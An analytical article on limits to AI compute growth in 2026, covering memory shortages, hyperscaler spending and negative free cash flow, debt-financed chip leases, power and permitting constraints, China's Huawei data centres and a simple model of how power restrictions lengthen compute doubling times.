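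AI companies can outbid the makers of consumer electronics for memory. Microsoft's revenue from Windows licences and devices fell 22% in the third quarter, and its Xbox hardware revenue fell 14%. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room* attributes the declines to higher prices caused by the memory shortage.

Chip output is still growing fast, but there is a shortage because demand is growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is a tenth of all the AI compute that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data centre products in its latest quarter and expects total revenue of $130 billion in the next one, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, an article on the German investor site Aktiencheck.

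### Money

The four largest hyperscalers spent about $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The spending figures in the table come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) and, for Microsoft's quarter, from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). The figures for *free cash flow*, the cash left from a company's operations after capital expenditure, come from Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays the Financial Times. The last column shows when Epoch AI, extrapolating from data up to early 2026, expected each company's free cash flow to reach zero.

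| Company | Capital expenditure, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Forecast spending, 2026 | Zero free cash flow on trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion | Early 2027 |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion | Q3 2028 |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion | Q3 2027 |
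| All four | $210 billion | −$26 billion | $720–740 billion | Q3 2026, including Oracle |

Epoch AI found that these companies' capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing by 23%. It expected capital expenditure to overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter, and it did. Alphabet and Meta reached that point two to four quarters earlier than their own trends implied, but one quarter is weak evidence, and Alphabet's included a European fine and a large inventory bill.

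A company with negative free cash flow can still make a profit, because its accounts spread the cost of chips and buildings over several years. Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever in the same quarter. But a company in this position has to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing its spending.

So far investors have supplied the money. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle raised about $255 billion in shares and debt in roughly the first five months of 2026, more than twice what they raised in all of 2025. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America expects hyperscalers to spend $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their own cash flow will cover. That shortfall is smaller than the $255 billion investors provided in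 less than half of 2026.

They could still change their minds. Chittum reports that Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value in one day after reporting its results. A fall in share prices would not stop construction at once, because companies have signed contracts years ahead. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun.

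AI labs depend even more on outside money because their plans cost far more than they earn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a plan that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. A company set up for the purpose is borrowing $34.5 billion in stages to buy more than 1 GW of TPU systems. It leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and it covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit.

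Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom backs, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it does not back, which is also repaid last. The developers of the buildings have similar support. They borrowed about $15.2 billion for 1.43 GW of computing capacity, and Google covers part of the loss if their tenant, the cloud company Fluidstack, stops paying rent.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That is convincing for 2026, but it depends on suppliers' guarantees. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to extend the scheme to more than 20 GW by 2028. At $30 billion of backing per gigawatt, the guarantees would reach $600 billion. Lenders might then doubt that suppliers could honour them in a slump.

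Smaller cloud companies already find money harder to get. The Information, reporting on a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, names capital as the main bottleneck. All three have to keep raising money to buy more chips. Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, in *微軟資本支出低於預期*, reports that rising interest rates have made investors worry about whether such companies can keep borrowing. Microsoft rents capacity from some of them, so their funding problems can delay its own expansion.

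Interest rates matter more to these projects than electricity prices. Chips and buildings in Anthropic's deals cost roughly $45 billion per gigawatt. Raising the interest rate on that sum by one percentage point would add $450 million a year, almost as much as the around $526 million a gigawatt site spends on electricity annually.

### Are chips waiting for power, or sites waiting for chips?

Chips should pile up in warehouses if sites are the tighter limit, and powered buildings should stand empty if chips are. The United States has at least one clear case of chips piling up for lack of sites.

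Singh (2026), in *Explained*, relays a Business Insider report based on Amazon's internal emails. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia racks in August 2026 and around $3 billion every month after that, and it was storing some of them until it had power for them. Even if it had stored all $8 billion of racks expected by the end of September, they would need only about 0.2 GW, at the price per gigawatt in Anthropic's chip deal. That is under 1% of the new capacity the world needs in a year to stay on trend. The report is still a warning, because other companies may have the same problem and have little reason to publicise chips they cannot use.

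Jassy was more optimistic on Amazon's results call, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 2.3 million a year, and that customers took the capacity almost as soon as it was ready. This quick uptake shows strong demand, but the installation rate excludes chips still in warehouses.

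Microsoft was the only one of the four to cut its spending forecast in October, by $5 billion, or 3%. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reports that companies renting chips to Microsoft were delivering capacity late. Mint suggests that power shortages and local opposition may have contributed, but Microsoft cited neither. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said "we still have demand that exceeds supply".

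In the third quarter, Microsoft spent about 75% of its capital expenditure on short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier. This could be because Microsoft had finished buildings to fill, which would mean that chips were its tighter limit, or because it now rents more of its buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, but a shortage of any input would raise that price.

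Evidence that permits are the limit comes mostly from individual projects. Oracle sent a *force majeure* notice over Project Jupiter after New Mexico officials blocked the route of its gas pipeline, according to a digest of press coverage in The Week. With such a notice, a company claims that events outside its control excuse it from a contract, so it protects Oracle even if the delay turns out to be short. Google halted work on two data centres in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review. Neither company cut its total spending plans as a result.

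The best reason to think memory limits compute growth before electricity does is that buyers are still bidding up memory prices. A company with nowhere to put its chips would eventually order fewer, though fear of missing out can keep orders high for a while. *The AI infrastructure paradox* (Forss, 2026) describes over-ordering and under-building as happening together, and a Bloomberg columnist quoted by The Week warns that AI companies could end up with too many chips and too few places to run them. Electricity could become the first limit in 2027, when Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the American grid to run out of spare firm capacity.

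### China has the power but lacks the chips

In China, electricity is easier to get than chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research firm Rhodium Group, rates China ahead in energy but the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

The Chinese state also strongly influences where data centres go. Its "East Data, West Compute" programme steers them from the crowded east to western regions with more land and power. China had 633 large and hyperscale data centres in 2023, a year into the programme (Hanso, 2025, *More than Meets the AI*). Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia pay up to half the power bills of data centres that use Chinese chips, according to a blog by the software company NineTwoThree.

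Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has had these advantages. Epoch AI nevertheless found in November 2026 that its computing capacity was just 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is closer to 5.5% of Colossus 2's current 1.475 million. (The 104,000 expected by late December would make it 7%.)

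Horinger has 170 MW of IT power, 14% as much as Colossus 2, and each megawatt there yields only about 40% as much compute. It cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with roughly $32,000 at OpenAI's Abilene site. Huawei did not build it unusually fast either. The first building opened 20 months after workers began clearing the land in October 2023.

Epoch AI also cites a report that companies use about 76% of the server racks in the wider Horinger area. The unused quarter could be powered space waiting for chips, and such space is very hard to find in America. Weak demand for ordinary computing might also explain some of the unused racks.

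Huawei's main bottleneck is memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. But Nvidia also gets more computing out of each gigabyte, and that lead is growing. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep American export controls, calculates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

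Chinese developers are planning larger sites anyway. DeepSeek is reportedly planning a data centre of about 1 GW in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, which could start running in late 2027 or early 2028 (The Next Web, *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*). If it had as much compute per megawatt as Horinger, it would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents, a third of what Colossus 2 already has.

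### A simple model of wider restrictions

Suppose electricity were the only limit, and every site with power could get chips. On Epoch AI's trend since 2022, compute grows 3.3-fold a year, because better chips multiply it by 1.4 and extra power multiplies it by 2.36. The world therefore adds 1.36 times as much power for AI each year as it had at the start of that year.

Now let restrictions remove a share *r* of each year's additions. Compute grows each year by a factor of

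1.4 × (1 + 1.36 × (1 − *r*)).

If *r* is 10%, the factor is 1.4 × 2.22, or 3.11. The doubling time is then 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3.11, or 7.3 months.

| Share of new power removed worldwide | Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time | Compute after three years, compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.30-fold | 7.0 months | 100% |
| 10% | 3.11-fold | 7.3 months | 84% |
| 25% | 2.83-fold | 8.0 months | 63% |
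| 50% | 2.35-fold | 9.7 months | 36% |
| 100% | 1.40-fold | 24.7 months | 8% |

Compute growth is hard to slow in this model because the remaining power additions keep compounding and chips keep improving. Losing 10% of new power for three years would leave compute less than two months behind schedule, and losing half would leave it about ten months behind.

The last row is too optimistic, at least at first. With no new power, compute can grow only if owners replace old chips with better ones, and in a fleet growing this fast, few chips are old. About 58% of the power would go to chips installed within the past year, and only about 3% to chips that will turn five within the next year. If owners replaced only the chips turning five, compute would grow by about 5% in the first year. To reach 1.4-fold growth, they would have to scrap nearly everything more than a year old, about two fifths of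 the fleet.

Slow grid connections and permits that delay every project can reduce compute more than outright refusals of a few projects. If every project in the world slipped by six months, compute on any given date would be 45% lower, because the trend multiplies it by 1.82 in half a year. The gap would then stay at 45%, since growth would continue at the old rate. Removing 10% of new power every year would take about ten years to produce a gap that large.

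At the slower, more recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, compute doubles every 9.1 months without restrictions, every 9.5 months if restrictions block 10% of new power, and every 12.5 months if they block half. A universal six-month delay would lower compute by 37%.

### How much of this could American refusals cause?

Restrictions in the United States affect only its share of the world's new capacity. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article, estimates that the country controls more than 70% of deployed AI compute. That may include chips that American companies run abroad, so 70% is probably too high for the share of new power located in the United States. The next table still uses 70%, with the 3.3-fold trend, and shows what happens if companies replace none of the lost capacity or replace half of it on time in another county, state or country.

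| Share of new American power removed | Doubling time if none is replaced | Doubling time if half is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 months | 7.1 months |
| 50% | 8.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 100% | 12.3 months | 8.6 months |

After a discount for projects that would never have opened, the cancellations of early 2026 would amount to 13% to 33% of yearly American capacity additions, depending on which forecast is right. In the model, losses of that size raise the doubling time from 7.0 months to 7.3 to 7.9 months if nobody replaces the capacity, or 7.1 to 7.4 months if companies replace half of it.

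Nobody has measured how much of the blocked capacity companies replace. Half seems a reasonable assumption when a few counties refuse data centers, but much too high for a national halt, because few other countries could take tens of gigawatts quickly. The bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose would also stop upgrades and projects already under construction, so its effect could be larger than the estimate in the bottom row.

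### What would make the model wrong?

The model's biggest simplification is assuming that power is always the limit. If memory is scarcer, as it probably is now, companies can lose some sites without losing any compute. The model also leaves out the costlier sites that become worth building when others are refused. For both reasons, it probably overstates the effect of refusals in 2026 and 2027.

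The model could understate the effect around 2028 to 2030, because memory makers may have caught up with demand by then. It also treats all gigawatts alike, but many restrictions apply only to sites large enough to matter for AI.

The figure for chip efficiency is also uncertain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months while their power needs doubled every year, so performance per watt rose only 1.26-fold a year. At that rate, losing half of new power would raise the doubling time of compute to 10.1 months, and a complete halt to new power would raise it to three years.

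Finance could slow compute growth before restrictions do. Forecasts of spending in 2027 range from Fitzgerald's $1 trillion for four companies to $1.3 trillion for five, from Nvidia's Colette Kress. They imply that spending will grow by about 37 to 73%. If each dollar buys 30% more compute every year, as was usual before memory prices rose, these companies' compute purchases would grow between 1.8-fold and 2.2-fold, compared with about 2.5-fold recently. Slower spending would also reduce the need for new sites, so some refusals would no longer affect total compute.

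### Who would run short first?

A shortage of sites would probably affect the leading AI labs last, because they can outbid most other users for data centres that are already running. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably under half. The rest went to other cloud customers, smaller AI developers, and uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

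Suppose a shortage cut the world's total compute by 10%, and the two labs paid whatever it took to keep all the compute they had planned to use, which was a fifth of the original total. Everyone else's compute would then fall by 12.5%.

In 2026 Anthropic resolved one shortage by agreeing to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave it a large, working data centre without a new grid connection or a zoning hearing.

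Small companies and researchers who rent chips by the hour have less protection, because price rises affect them immediately. People who pay AI companies a flat monthly fee also notice shortages early. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that companies usually limit flat-fee plans because someone who uses a model ten times as much costs the company about ten times as much but pays the same. Companies can also save compute by sending easy questions to a smaller model.

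The labs' advantage would shrink as they took over more of the world's compute. In Epoch AI's example, two labs together start with 20% and grow a third faster than the total each year. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. By then there would be few other users left to outbid, and a shortage of new sites would slow the labs too.
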